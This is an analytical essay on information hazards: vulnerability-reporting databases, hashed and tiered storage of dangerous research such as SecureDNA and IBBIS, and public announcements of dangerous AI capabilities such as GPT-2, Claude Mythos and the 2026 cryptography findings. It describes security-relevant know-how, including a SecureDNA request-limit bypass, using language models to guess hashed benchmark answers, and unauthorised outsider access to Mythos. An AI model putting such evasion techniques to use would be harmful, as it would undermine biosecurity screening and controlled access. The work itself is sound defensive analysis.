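Security experts objected to this while the law was still a draft. Civil-society groups and other organisations made the argument in a June 2023 letter, published as EDRi's *Make vulnerability disclosure in the Cyber Resilience Act more secure, not less* (2023). In October, 56 experts (by EFF's count) from companies and research groups signed another letter, reprinted in R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter Urging Reconsideration of the Vulnerability Disclosure Requirements* (2023). They warned that dozens of agencies would share a real-time database of unrepaired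 flaws, "creating a tempting target for malicious actors". They also thought that governments might use the reports for spying, and feared that manufacturers would become less willing to accept reports from outside researchers if each one set off a wave of notifications.

A report need not contain full technical details, but the signatories argued that a skilled person can reconstruct a flaw just from knowing that it exists. This attention hazard should be most serious when a report names a small product, because there are few places to look for the flaw.

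The signatories wanted the reporting duty either removed or changed in four ways, and they got one of the changes more or less as they asked. The law covers only flaws that a malicious actor has exploited, so a researcher's good-faith testing does not trigger a report. The signatories also asked that manufacturers report a flaw only after a fix was public, but the law kept the 24-hour deadline. The articles on reporting do not prohibit agencies from using the flaws for intelligence or attack, and they do not adopt the international disclosure standard that the signatories wanted as a baseline.

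Lawmakers added other safeguards instead. Agencies may share information about an unrepaired flaw only under strict security rules and with those who need to know. The national team that first receives a report may also delay passing it on. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/881* (2026) permits this if the risks of sharing exceed the benefits, handling restrictions would not be enough, and one of these conditions applies:

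- the manufacturer expects a fix or other remedy within 72 hours
- the report contains enough information to create an exploit
- a partial report would give the other teams enough to protect people
- the flaw is part of a coordinated disclosure that is still under way

A team can also withhold reports from a counterpart that has suffered a breach or runs outdated software, while still sending them to the others. If the platform itself is breached, teams may stop using it to share reports until ENISA confirms that it is secure. Under the regulation's preamble they "should" stop, but under the binding article this is optional.

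In particularly exceptional circumstances, ENISA at first receives only notice that a report exists and that someone raised security concerns, along with general information about the product and the exploit. This keeps the details in one country. But together the notices form a short list of the reports that manufacturers consider most sensitive, so an adversary who could read only ENISA's records would learn which products to study first.

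ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, updated on 15 October 2026, describes how the platform works. A manufacturer can have one main representative and up to 20 others, and each can read all of that manufacturer's submitted reports. They log in with personal accounts that require a second proof of identity. New representatives can submit up to 20 reports before a national team has checked that they work for the manufacturer. This avoids delaying urgent warnings but could let in false ones. National teams and selected manufacturers helped test the platform's security before it opened.

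The platform does not yet accept voluntary reports, so it contains only severe incidents and flaws that somebody is already exploiting. Stealing these flaws would do less damage than stealing unknown ones, since at least one attacker already has each of them. But a thief would know that every flaw had worked in a real attack. When ENISA adds voluntary reporting, the platform will also collect flaws that attackers may not know about, which will make it more valuable to steal from.

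### China's 2021 rule

China requires companies to report much more. Under a rule that took effect in September 2021, companies doing business there must report flaws in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours, even if no one is exploiting them. Researchers may not publish a flaw before a patch is available unless they coordinate with the product's owner and the ministry, and they may not publish exploit code at all. According to the law firm Garrigues, a supplier that fails to report or repair a flaw can be fined up to 500,000 yuan.

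| | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws that companies must report | Those that attackers are already exploiting | All those they discover, exploited or not |
| First deadline | 24 hours | 48 hours |
| First recipients | A national response team and, normally, ENISA | The industry ministry |
| Later recipients | Response teams where the product is on sale | The police ministry and the national response centre |

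Most critics of the Chinese system worry about the people who have lawful access to it. *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023) found that the industry ministry must share reports of software flaws with the national response centre, whose partners include the Beijing office of a bureau of the Ministry of State Security and a company that has worked for the Chinese military. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022) states as fact that the security ministry exploits flaws submitted to the government. The owner of the repository may therefore be an adversary to people outside China whose software has these flaws.

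There is some evidence that the 2021 rule itself led to more attacks, but it is limited. Cary and Del Rosso cite a 2022 Microsoft report that Chinese hacking groups were using more flaws unknown to the software's makers, which Microsoft called a "likely" result of the rule. They acknowledge that Microsoft had less than a year of data. The security ministry also gets flaws from the database whose late entries Recorded Future studied. Cary and Del Rosso calculate that the database's 151 partner companies must together supply at least 1,955 flaws a year, so an increase in attacks could have come from these flaws rather than those reported under the rule.

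Less information also reached the public. One Chinese database published a few hundred flaws in industrial control systems each year from 2018 to 2020, but only ten in 2022. Its operators may have been waiting for patches before publishing, but patches should have followed if the ministry were passing reports on to manufacturers. Cary and Del Rosso therefore suspect that some manufacturers never hear about the flaws. One foreign company told them that it was submitting its own flaws as required and receiving nothing in return. This is a single anonymous account, though it fits the figures.

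The ministry's store consists of five databases for different kinds of product, including cars and mobile applications. They share a login system, and anyone who breached it might get into all of them, so in the model they are closer to one store than to five.

### The case for a central store

Central stores have advantages, and without one the information is usually still recorded somewhere. Before the European platform, a manufacturer warning several countries would have had to contact each authority separately, leaving copies in many mailboxes. An institution with one store can also protect it better. CISA's encryption may have kept the chemical-facility intrusion from becoming a disaster, and a hundred separate offices would probably not all have managed their keys so well.

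A theft is also easier to investigate when the reports are kept in one well-run store. Mozilla could warn its users and repair the remaining flaws because it had a log of every report the attacker had opened. Someone who copies a report from a forwarded email may leave no trace. However, central storage makes such an audit possible without guaranteeing it. Microsoft's database was also central, yet the company and its former staff still disagreed about what the thieves had used.

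Governments want these reports mainly for faster warning. If attackers exploit a flaw in one country, teams elsewhere can look for the same attack before it reaches them. Cary and Del Rosso think the Chinese system may give Chinese defenders an advantage over American ones, if security companies can read the reports and write rules to detect attacks before a patch exists. They could not confirm that companies have this access.

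Even so, they advise the United States against copying it. The American government doesn't defend private networks, so it could do little with the reports, and a shared database would be "a significant target for foreign intelligence services". They prefer publishing flaws sooner so that every company can respond. They also cite figures from 2018 and 2019 showing that makers patched flaws an average of nine days after a report, which leaves little time for a central collection to be useful. That argument is weaker for flaws that take months to repair, as three of the flaws in the stolen Firefox reports did.

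A team can often warn people without sharing everything it knows. The European rules allow a partial report if it gives other teams enough to protect themselves. Splitting the sensitive details between stores could further reduce what a single theft or leak exposes.

Central storage is easiest to justify when the contents soon lose their value. Cary and Del Rosso write that software vulnerabilities are "like raspberries" because they go bad fast, and after a few months a thief may find little worth taking. But a method for making a pathogen more dangerous could stay useful for decades. A store with a 2 percent chance of a breach every year has about a 45 percent chance of at least one breach in 30 years.

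## Ways to mark and store dangerous work with less exposure

Some dangerous research stays useful to an adversary for decades, so anyone who flags or stores it has to limit what outsiders can learn for that long. Outsiders can learn from a danger label, an official reaction, a gap where information used to appear, publicity about an attempt to suppress the work, or theft of the stored material. No single safeguard prevents all five, and most safeguards that reduce one can make another worse.

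### Broad rules and decoys

A rule that treats harmless and dangerous work alike makes it hard for outsiders to tell which is dangerous. Suppose a funder requires every project on respiratory viruses to keep its laboratory protocols in a locked archive. An outsider who finds a protocol locked or missing learns only that the project concerns a respiratory virus, which was already clear from the title.

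Restricting access under a general rule does not mark any particular project as dangerous, as a deliberately broad danger label does, and locking a file takes far fewer resources than a committee review. CEPI, which funds vaccine development, plans to use one restricted-access system for dual-use data, human genomes, clinical records and commercially licensed material, so a locked file would not necessarily be dangerous.

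The rule loses its value if the funder makes exceptions. Suppose 5 of 100 locked protocols are dangerous, and researchers persuade the funder to release 80 of the harmless ones. One in four of the remaining protocols is then dangerous, up from one in twenty. To avoid this, the funder has to keep harmless work locked and accept the complaints. It also has to decide what the rule covers. Jaime Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American security organisation, calls it an open question whether restrictions on biological data should cover only human pathogens or much more.

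Decoys are false entries added to a list to waste an adversary's time, as American censors did with the names of elements in 1943. If a list contains 10 real entries and 90 decoys, an adversary who can't tell them apart has to check about 9 entries on average to find a real one. That is a serious obstacle if each check takes a month in a laboratory, but hardly one if a computer can do it in a minute.

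Good decoys are hard to make. Readers can easily spot an invented paper because no journal contains it. Listing a real but harmless paper is unfair to its authors. Defenders also need to know which entries to ignore, and anyone who has that information can leak it.

### Identical replies and fixed delays

The US Department of Energy answers "no comment" to every question on certain subjects to avoid revealing anything by its reactions, but some services can't give the same reply to every request. According to Biohub's *Request for Research Access*, scientists who want to use restricted keywords or sequences on its biological AI platform must fill in a form and wait up to 30 days for a review. When the platform stops a user, they presumably learn that the keyword or sequence is restricted. A service that has to refuse some requests and grant others can only limit how many each person makes.

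A journal can hide which papers are under security review by placing a fixed embargo, such as 60 days, on every paper on the subject. Suppose 1,000 such papers arrive each year and 10 of them need a review. Holding only those 10 for 60 days causes 600 days of delay in total, while holding all 1,000 causes 60,000. The full embargo would also leave about 160 unpublished papers waiting at any time, so a thief could steal more of them.

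The embargo also has to outlast the slowest review. In late 2023, researchers at Microsoft found that AI tools could redesign toxic proteins to evade the software DNA suppliers use to screen orders. Bruce Wittmann, one of the researchers, said on a Microsoft Research podcast that the major screening platforms had a first repair within a week or two. The team wrote its paper within a month, then spent a year and a half to nearly two years deciding what to publish. An embargo timed to the repair would have expired long before that decision. Extending it until the team decided would have delayed every other paper in the field for almost two years.

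### Hashed lists

A hash is a fixed-length code that a computer calculates from a piece of data. The same data always gives the same code, but running the calculation backwards is impractical. Websites use hashes to check passwords without storing them. An institution can similarly replace each entry on a list of dangerous items with its hash, so that anyone who steals the list gets only codes. To find out whether an item is on the list, a checker hashes the item and looks for a matching code.

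The thief can still guess. If only a million answers are possible and each guess takes one second, one processor could try them all in about 12 days, and 1,000 processors could do it in about 17 minutes. On average, they would find a particular answer in half that time. A hash therefore protects an entry only if there are too many possible entries to try. A hashed list of people's names or common chemicals would be easy to crack.

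If all the entries are hashed the same way, one 17-minute search cracks the whole list. The compiler can prevent this by adding a different piece of text, called a salt, to each entry before hashing it. Even a thief who knows the salts then has to repeat the search for each entry, so cracking 100 entries takes about 28 hours. But an honest checker who doesn't know which entry to compare also has to try every salt. At one second per hash, checking a single item against 10,000 salted entries takes nearly three hours.

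Hashes also match only exact copies. If someone changes one letter of an item, its hash changes completely and the checker misses it. The compiler can add likely variations to the list, but only those they think of in advance.

### The Hashmarks proposal

*Hashmarks* (Bricman, 2023) proposes a way to test what AI models know about dangerous subjects. Such a test needs questions with known answers, but an answer key on biological weapons would be a guide to making them. Bricman would publish the questions in readable form and hash the answers.

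Experts write questions and hash their own answers, using each question as the salt. An auditor then sends the questions to the other experts, who hash their answers the same way. The auditor keeps only the questions on which enough experts gave matching hashes, and so can check that they agree without seeing a readable answer. Anyone who later tests a model knows which question each hash belongs to, so the salts don't slow the comparison.

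Bricman suggests a deliberately slow hash that takes about a minute to compute on one core of an ordinary processor. At that speed, the 17-minute search would take about 17 hours. The questions should also have obscure, unambiguous answers, since anyone could get the answer to a yes-or-no question in two guesses.

An attacker can save most of this time by using a language model to generate the most likely answers. If the right answer is among the model's first hundred guesses, one processor core can find it in less than two hours. Bricman replies that the aim is only to make guessing less attractive than other ways of getting the information, and that a model that guesses this well must already contain part of the answer. The reply is reasonable, but the protection is weaker now because models have improved so much since 2023.

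Bricman admits that the readable questions could still draw attention to dangerous topics, and that hiding the answers might provoke people to look for them. Some of those people might mean no harm and simply enjoy showing that they can break the protection. Hiding the questions as well is difficult because the model under test has to read them. Bricman considers releasing the questions in stages, with the answers to one stage unlocking the next, but this would concentrate attention on the first stage.

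Adding less sensitive questions as decoys would spread attention more thinly but make the test harder to interpret. If 10 of 100 questions are really dangerous, a model could score 90 percent and still get all 10 wrong. Bricman calls this extremely unlikely, and the chance would be about 1 in 17 trillion if the errors fell at random, but the dangerous questions are probably harder than the decoys. The auditor could score the dangerous questions separately, but would then have to keep a list of them.

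### How SecureDNA hides its list

SecureDNA is a free system that checks orders for custom DNA against a list of dangerous sequences. Its designers wanted to keep both the list and the orders secret, since an order may contain trade secrets. Baum, Berlips and colleagues (2026), in *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*, explain why ordinary hashing wasn't enough.

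The system compares pieces of DNA as short as 30 letters. DNA has four letters, so there are 4^30, or about 10^18, possible pieces of that length. If a computer can calculate a billion fast hashes a second, 1,000 such computers can try every piece in about two weeks. A slow hash would protect the list but delay honest customers. An order of 1,000 letters contains 971 overlapping pieces of 30 letters, and a single processor core calculating one hash a minute would need 16 hours to check it.

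SecureDNA instead uses a keyed hash, which nobody can calculate without a secret number called a key. The key stays on separate servers, and the check works like this:

1. The company or machine making the DNA, called the synthesiser, divides the order into short overlapping pieces and disguises each one with a random number.
2. The key servers apply the secret key to the disguised pieces, which they can't read, and limit how many pieces they process.
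3. The synthesiser removes the disguise, which leaves a keyed hash of each piece.
4. A database compares these hashes with its own table and reports whether any match.
5. If there is a match, the synthesiser refuses the order unless the customer has authorisation.

Systems of this kind commonly rely on the fact that the order in which we raise a number to powers doesn't matter:

(x^b)^k = (x^k)^b

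The synthesiser raises a piece x to a random power b. The servers raise the result to the power k, their key, and the synthesiser then undoes b to get x^k. The servers never receive x itself, and the synthesiser never learns k because the calculation uses a number system in which working out k from the result is impractical.

Baum and colleagues claim that the system reveals nothing about the order to the key servers and shows the synthesiser only whether something matched. They tested it on 67 million letters of DNA from suppliers in the United States, Europe and China, and report very few false alarms. This is good evidence that the system wouldn't burden honest customers, but it doesn't show how well the list would withstand an attack.

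The design depends on synthesisers wanting to avoid making dangerous DNA, because software can't stop a company that controls its own machines. It also depends on an effective limit on requests, because customers learn from every refusal that something in the order is on the list. Someone who could submit unlimited orders could gradually reconstruct the list. The 2024 version of *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* describes a further defence, in which the system counts each synthesiser's matches and looks for patterns that suggest guessing.

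Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System*, found a way around the system's limit on requests. The servers never confirmed which synthesiser had connected to them. If an honest synthesiser connected to a server that an attacker controlled, the attacker could pose as that synthesiser and use up its allowance of requests. The mathematics of the keyed hash was sound, and version 1.1.0 of the software fixed the procedure for identifying users.

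When Sherman and colleagues reported this attack, the SecureDNA team replied that the list's secrecy was not very important, partly because most known hazards are already public. The team thought secrecy mattered more for the few new hazards that are not yet widely known. But the system's own documentation had called for protecting the list "at the highest possible level", and Sherman and colleagues point out that a much simpler design would be enough if secrecy didn't matter.

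The team's reply is convincing for pathogens on published government control lists. It is weaker for the viruses the compilers added because scientists had described them as possible causes of a pandemic. Choosing those viruses adds an expert judgement to scattered information. The system also covers some altered versions of dangerous sequences, and Baum and colleagues say anyone who knew which versions it covers could evade it.

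Baum and colleagues suggest that governments could one day use the system to screen for a new threat without publicly acknowledging it. A laboratory with a legitimate interest in the threat might still discover it when a supplier refused its order.

### Splitting a secret

Anyone who steals SecureDNA's key can make unlimited guesses at what is on the list, so the designers split the key between several servers using Shamir secret sharing. A straight line on a graph shows how this works. Suppose the secret is the height at which the line crosses the vertical axis, and each server holds one point on the line. Any two points determine the line and reveal the secret, but a single point reveals nothing, because lines through it can cross the axis at any height. Using a curve that takes three points to determine means that three servers are needed to recover the secret.

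Baum and colleagues give an example in which a key is split among five servers, any three of which can together do the work. Suppose each server has an independent 1 percent chance of a break-in before the key shares next change. The chance that a thief gets at least three shares in that time is about 1 in 100,000, compared with 1 in 100 for a key on one server. The service also keeps running if two servers fail. Changing the shares regularly makes old ones useless, so a thief can't collect them slowly over several years.

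Splitting the key protects much less if a flaw in shared software opens every server at once, as in the earlier model of ten stores. Sherman and colleagues report that one central body, the SecureDNA Foundation, still generates the key, issues the master certificates that identify users, and releases the software. Whoever compiles the list also has a readable copy, which splitting the key does not protect.

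An institution could split a dangerous research method in the same way, but reviewers who need to judge the whole method would have to reassemble it, and during the review it would be as exposed as if nobody had split it.

### Tiered access through IBBIS

Scientists often need to read dangerous material, which a hashed list doesn't allow. Under tiered access, a gatekeeper lets some people read it after checks, which are stricter for more sensitive material. *Science* seems to have been the first leading journal to adopt this for an information hazard, when it published the Microsoft study by Wittmann and colleagues in October 2025.

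The study used AI to redesign 72 toxins and viral proteins in many ways, and tested whether screening software still recognised them. The software missed many of the redesigned proteins, but caught far more after its makers updated it. Nobody made the proteins in a laboratory, so nobody knows how many would have been harmful. The team told DNA suppliers about the problem and the fix around July 2024, and published a cautious version that December.

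*Science* at first rejected the paper. The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025) reports that the description was too vague for other scientists to reproduce the work, which was partly intentional. The team then arranged for the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit, to hold the sensitive material.

Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* explains that applicants give IBBIS their identity, affiliation and intended use, and that a committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request. Approved users sign an agreement with non-disclosure terms. Tessa Alexanian of IBBIS told Microsoft Research that the team sorted the restricted data into three tiers:

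| Tier | What it contains |
|---|---|
| First | The redesigned protein sequences |
| Second | The sequences and whether the screening software flagged each one |
| Third | The code that produced the results |

The second tier shows how a label can be more dangerous than the data it describes. An adversary with only the sequences of the roughly 70,000 redesigned proteins wouldn't know which had escaped detection, but one who also had the test results could pick those out.

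The team decided what to restrict by asking how much each item would add to what a malicious person could already do. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* reports that the researchers saw little point in excluding anyone with the skills to repeat the experiment within a few hours. By this standard, they could publish much more than they had in December 2024. Alexanian said some experts found the paper more convincing than earlier warnings about AI and biology because it contained real data.

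IBBIS gives rejected applicants its reasons and invites them to respond. This is fair to a scientist with an unusual background, but a dishonest applicant also learns what to change. The rules allow IBBIS to release material once the danger has passed, and if it closes, another trusted organisation will take over. Microsoft provided an endowment to pay for the programme indefinitely. Many holders of dangerous data would struggle to raise a similar endowment.

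Every approved reader is another possible source of a leak. If each of 200 readers has an independent 0.1 percent chance of leaking the material in a year, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.999^200, or about 18 percent. If access to the most sensitive tier is limited to the 20 readers who need it, the chance of a leak from that tier is about 2 percent. Tiers help only if most readers need less than the full collection. A non-disclosure agreement also can't retrieve a file someone has already copied.

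Little public evidence yet shows how well the system works. Alexanian described it in 2025 as a pilot and said other holders of dangerous biological data were discussing similar arrangements. Neither Microsoft nor IBBIS seems to have published how many people have applied or how many the committee has refused. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) recommends tiers for AI tools as well as data, and argues that controlling access makes it possible to oversee how people use the tools.

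There is more experience with private warnings before publication. Alexanian, Beal and Lababidi report in *Coordinating Vulnerability Disclosure for Biosecurity Sequence Screening Tools* that a consortium of screening experts has already taken part in several joint responses to possible flaws, has drawn up agreements for sharing the data, and now plans a permanent working group. They note that flaws in biological screening often affect many tools at once, so a warning has to reach many organisations before anyone can safely publish.

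### Not collecting at all

Not compiling a list of dangerous work avoids the risk that the list will leak. If defenders need a list, its compilers can include only information that is already public. *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* describes how the makers of the Common Mechanism, free DNA-screening software from IBBIS, drew their first list only from public databases and limited it to protein sequences from regulated pathogens and toxins. They recognised that a more carefully selected list could show malicious people what to try.

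No one can learn about a new hazard from a list of regulated ones. Having no shared records is also dangerous. Baum and colleagues cite a test in which 36 of 38 suppliers shipped pieces of DNA that together were enough to make a dangerous virus, because no supplier could see what the others were selling. SecureDNA's answer is to keep hashed records of matches, which could reveal such a pattern without showing anyone the orders, but only if most suppliers take part.

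An institution that already publishes a list also can't stop adding to it without leaving a gap that readers may notice.

### Matching safeguards to leaks

Even a perfectly secure store can't hide what people have said in public. Even if nobody ever steals the IBBIS data, readers of *Science* know that AI can help someone evade DNA screening. The researchers made this label less useful to attackers by waiting to publish until suppliers had repaired their software. Most of the safeguards in the table can't make a label less useful.

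| Safeguard | Leaks it reduces | Leak it can make worse |
|---|---|---|
| Broad rules | Label, gap | Publicity, because more researchers have reason to complain |
| Decoys | Label, store | Publicity, if someone exposes the false entries |
| Identical replies | Reaction | Publicity, because people suspect a cover-up |
| Fixed embargoes | Gap | Store, because unpublished papers pile up |
| Hashed lists | Store | Publicity, if people treat the hidden entries as a challenge |
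| Split storage | Store | Store, because small thefts become more likely even as total loss becomes less likely |
| Tiered access | Publicity, store | Label, because the top tier marks the most dangerous material |
| Not collecting | Label, store | Gap, if the institution used to publish a list |

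## Announcing that an AI system or result is too dangerous to release

The Microsoft researchers who found a way around DNA screening published their study only after suppliers had repaired their software. AI companies have sometimes announced a danger much earlier by saying that they have a powerful model or result and won't release it. Even if a company withholds every technical detail, an adversary learns that such a model or result is possible, roughly where to look for it, and who has a copy worth stealing.

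### What adversaries and defenders learn

Knowing that something is possible can make it worth attempting. Suppose finding a weakness in an encryption method would be worth ten times what a government's code-breakers would spend searching for it. If they think the search has a 5 percent chance of success, the expected return is half the cost, so they should spend the money elsewhere. If a credible company then announces that it has found a weakness, they might raise their estimate to 90 percent, and the expected return becomes nine times the cost.

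A hint about where to look shortens the search. If one of ten encryption methods is weak and each takes a year to test, code-breakers who test them in random order need five and a half years on average to find it. The average falls to a year and a half if a company reassures the public that eight of the methods are safe.

An announcement gives defenders time to prepare, but it helps only those who speed up by more than the adversary does. Suppose an adversary would find a weakness in an encryption scheme after 12 months without an announcement and after 8 months with one. An operator who would have taken 36 months to replace its encryption, but takes 6 because of the announcement, avoids 24 months of exposure. An operator who takes 36 months either way is exposed for 28 months instead of 24.

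### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a passage of text in fluent prose. The company published a paper on the model's design and released a version about one-twelfth the size, but withheld the full model, the training data and the training code. It feared that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and mass-produce abuse, spam and phishing messages. OpenAI called this an experiment and said it wasn't sure the decision was right.

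Headlines called the model too dangerous to release. OpenAI had given some journalists early access, and critics accused it of seeking publicity. They also complained that other researchers couldn't check OpenAI's claims without the model. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, nearly nine months after the announcement.

By then others had copied GPT-2. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, tried to reproduce the full model and planned to publish the result. He changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and others, and argued that researchers should get used to restraint before someone built an actually dangerous model. His copy also turned out to be weaker than the original. In August two recent Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published a copy, which they estimated would cost about $50,000 in cloud computing. GPT-2's fame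 probably encouraged both projects, although such a capable model would have attracted imitators anyway.

OpenAI also looked for misuse of GPT-2. In its 2019 report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, it said it had found people discussing misuse on public forums, but no sign that they had acted on it. The company thought press coverage of its announcement had prompted these discussions, which had declined by May. The people seemed to know little about machine learning and to have no serious plans.

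This is some of the most direct evidence that announcing a danger can attract people with bad intentions. It also suggests the effect was small and brief, though OpenAI was judging the results of its own decision and could not see private conversations. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda, so the risk was real. AI-written spam and phishing became common a few years later, with much better models.

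### Arguments over publication norms

Later in 2019, Ovadya and Whittlestone treated what to release, when to release it and who should get it as separate decisions. Under this approach, a laboratory that withholds a model has dealt with only part of the risk, because its publicity can still create an attention hazard. OpenAI's staged release restricted access to GPT-2 without reducing the attention it drew.

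Many people in this debate borrowed ideas from software security, where coordinated disclosure was already common. Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe objected to this in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020). They argued that the effect of publishing depends on whether attackers would have got the knowledge anyway and can use it, and on whether defenders can find and spread a solution. A software company can often send a patch to millions of computers, but many misuses of AI exploit people and institutions, which are much harder to repair. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore concluded that publishing AI research does not necessarily favour defenders.

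OpenAI reported that its detector recognised about 95 percent of the text written by the full GPT-2 model. If the detector also wrongly flagged 5 percent of human writing, and GPT-2 wrote one in every hundred posts on a website, only about 16 percent of the flagged posts would be machine-written. The website therefore could not safely delete everything the detector flagged, whereas it could safely install a software patch.

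The argument applies less well to the announcements of 2026, which concerned flaws in software and encryption. Defenders can fix both, but patching software usually takes days or months, while replacing encryption across the internet takes years.

### Claude Mythos and Project Glasswing

In March 2026, before Anthropic was ready to announce Claude Mythos, *Fortune* reported finding a draft announcement of the model in website material that the company had left open to the public. The draft described the model as far better than any other at finding and exploiting software flaws.

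On 7 April Anthropic formally announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. It reported that the model had found thousands of severe, previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Its programme, Project Glasswing, gave access to partners such as Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. These partners and organisations were to repair as many flaws as possible before other developers had similar models.

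Anthropic described a few of the repaired flaws, including one that had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. More than 99 percent of the flaws were still unrepaired, so it withheld their details. It published hashes for some of these, which did not describe the flaws but would allow it to prove later that it had known about them. Attackers still learned that widely used programs contained many flaws that a good enough model could find.

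Bloomberg reported in April that outsiders in a private online group had been using Mythos since the day of the announcement. They reportedly got in through one of Anthropic's contractors, after guessing the model's online location from how the company had named earlier models. They seem to have wanted to try the model rather than attack anyone, and Anthropic said it had no evidence that they had affected its own systems. The group already looked for unreleased models as a hobby, so the announcement probably just drew its attention to this one.

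Others tried to match the model's results. The security company AISLE gave small, cheap models pieces of code containing some of the publicised flaws, and reported that many of the models could recognise them. But AISLE had already done most of the search by choosing the right code, so its test is better evidence of how much it helps to be told where to look than of how well small models can find flaws on their own.

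By the end of April, Britain's AI Security Institute had found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had hacking abilities similar to those of Mythos. The Mythos announcement can't have contributed much to those abilities, because training such a model takes months. But the finding suggests that Anthropic's partners had only a short head start.

### The December 2026 cryptography findings

On 2 December, the NSA and two other American agencies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use", but that these posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The same day, the NSA issued guidance telling operators of the most sensitive American networks to find and remove several encryption methods, according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026). Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that the discoveries were theirs.

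Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also confirmed the discovery. In *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026), its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, calls the discovery "new" and "valid". Whitehouse would not identify the algorithms or say whether an attack would need a quantum computer. He did rule out one explanation by saying that the discovery was separate from a theoretical attack on post-quantum encryption that Anthropic had published on 30 November.

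The affected type of encryption did not stay secret for long. *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today’s Encryption* (Tangermann, 2026) covers a *New York Times* report of 7 December that it was elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects websites, messages and bitcoin wallets.

| Date | What outsiders learned |
|---|---|
| 2 December | AI companies had found weaknesses in some encryption now in use |
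| 3 December | British officials considered the discovery new and valid |
| 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics, which did not affect the post-quantum standards |
| 6 December | Google had also told the government about faster-than-expected progress on related mathematics |
| 7 December | The weakness was reportedly in elliptic-curve cryptography |

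The companies have still not published their methods, the exact dates of their discoveries or the cost of an attack. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. If an attack does need a lot of computing power, few adversaries could use the discovery soon. Whitehouse also did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it.

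### Guessing the target from official advice

Valsorda (2026), who maintains widely used cryptographic software, had named the likely target within hours of the first warning. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda noticed that the NSA wanted operators to look for the common, smaller elliptic curves but still allowed a larger curve and RSA, another widely used method, for some purposes. Valsorda concluded that the smaller curves were "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought".

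Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, was less confident because the NSA had already made the same choices in earlier guidance. This is a strong objection, since the list is not evidence of a new attack if the agency would have given the same list without one. The *New York Times* report supports Valsorda's conclusion but doesn't show that the advisory revealed it.

Other people added hints. The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote that a reliable source had told him one common curve was broken, in the specialised sense that cryptographers use (Soghoian, 2026, *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*). Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, said he had been briefed. When asked what was affected, he advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was.

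The agencies could have avoided giving any hint by telling everyone to replace every older method at once, but that would have been slower and more expensive than replacing the weakest first.

### How markets reacted

Bitcoin fell from about $59,300 shortly after Prince's posts on the evening of 2 December to about $50,900 the next morning, according to *Cloudflare CEO Sparks Massive Crypto Sell-Off With Encryption Warning* (Torpey, 2026). Cryptocurrencies as a whole lost about $200 billion in 24 hours. Traders were also reacting to the government warnings, and forced sales by people who had borrowed to invest may have deepened the fall. Bitcoin had been declining since September.

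Bitcoin fell below $41,000 early on 5 December, according to Inquisitr's *Bitcoin falls below $41,000 in steepest weekly drop since at least 2022* (2026). By 7 December it was about $46,500, according to Tangermann's *Bitcoin Has Collapsed Spectacularly as Fear Spreads of AI Cracking Its Cryptography* (2026). If both prices are right, bitcoin rose about 13 percent from its 5 December low, so the companies' joint statement that day may have calmed some investors, though Tangermann thought it had done little to stop the fall.

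The fall in bitcoin's price was at least partly a reasonable response to the risk. Torpey noted at the time that nobody had shown the discoveries affected the mathematics bitcoin uses, but the later report suggests that they do. The price is still a poor measure of harm from an attention hazard, because it reflects what investors fear rather than what adversaries have learned.

### Whether silence would have been worse

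The secret was already getting out before the government said anything. People on social media were claiming that an AI had broken RSA, which now seems to be an exaggeration. According to VandeHei, companies and officials had been discussing the progress since the summer, so many people must have known. If officials had stayed silent, the rumours would probably have continued and operators would have had no trustworthy advice.

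The warning persuaded some defenders to hurry. Cloudflare moved its target for completing the switch to post-quantum encryption from 2029 to 2027. Whitehouse said that about 70 percent of British internet traffic already had this protection, and hoped the discovery would convince the remaining organisations that their deadlines weren't optional. But switching can't protect messages that an adversary has already copied, so for those messages the announcement does harm and has little benefit. Schneier (2026), in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, quotes the NSA as saying that adversaries are collecting encrypted information now to read later.

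A clearer warning might have done less damage. Soghoian, who writes about privacy and security, fears that panic will lead organisations to replace their encryption too quickly and take important systems offline. He complains that the experts who understood the findings were sworn to secrecy, leaving the public with scraps of information. Sabin (2026), in *AI's growing "cry wolf" problem strikes again*, worries that fewer people will believe the next warning. A similar panic broke out in October 2026 over flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. The flaws turned out to be much harder to exploit than early warnings suggested.

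Another way to keep quiet about dangerous research is to stop it. VandeHei reports that the administration asked the companies to pause this work, and that some intelligence officials feared China would steal it. Barrett (2026) reports in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* that the NSA disputes accounts that it asked for a pause. Mowshowitz (2026) cites Reuters in *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused* as confirming that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have paused the work.

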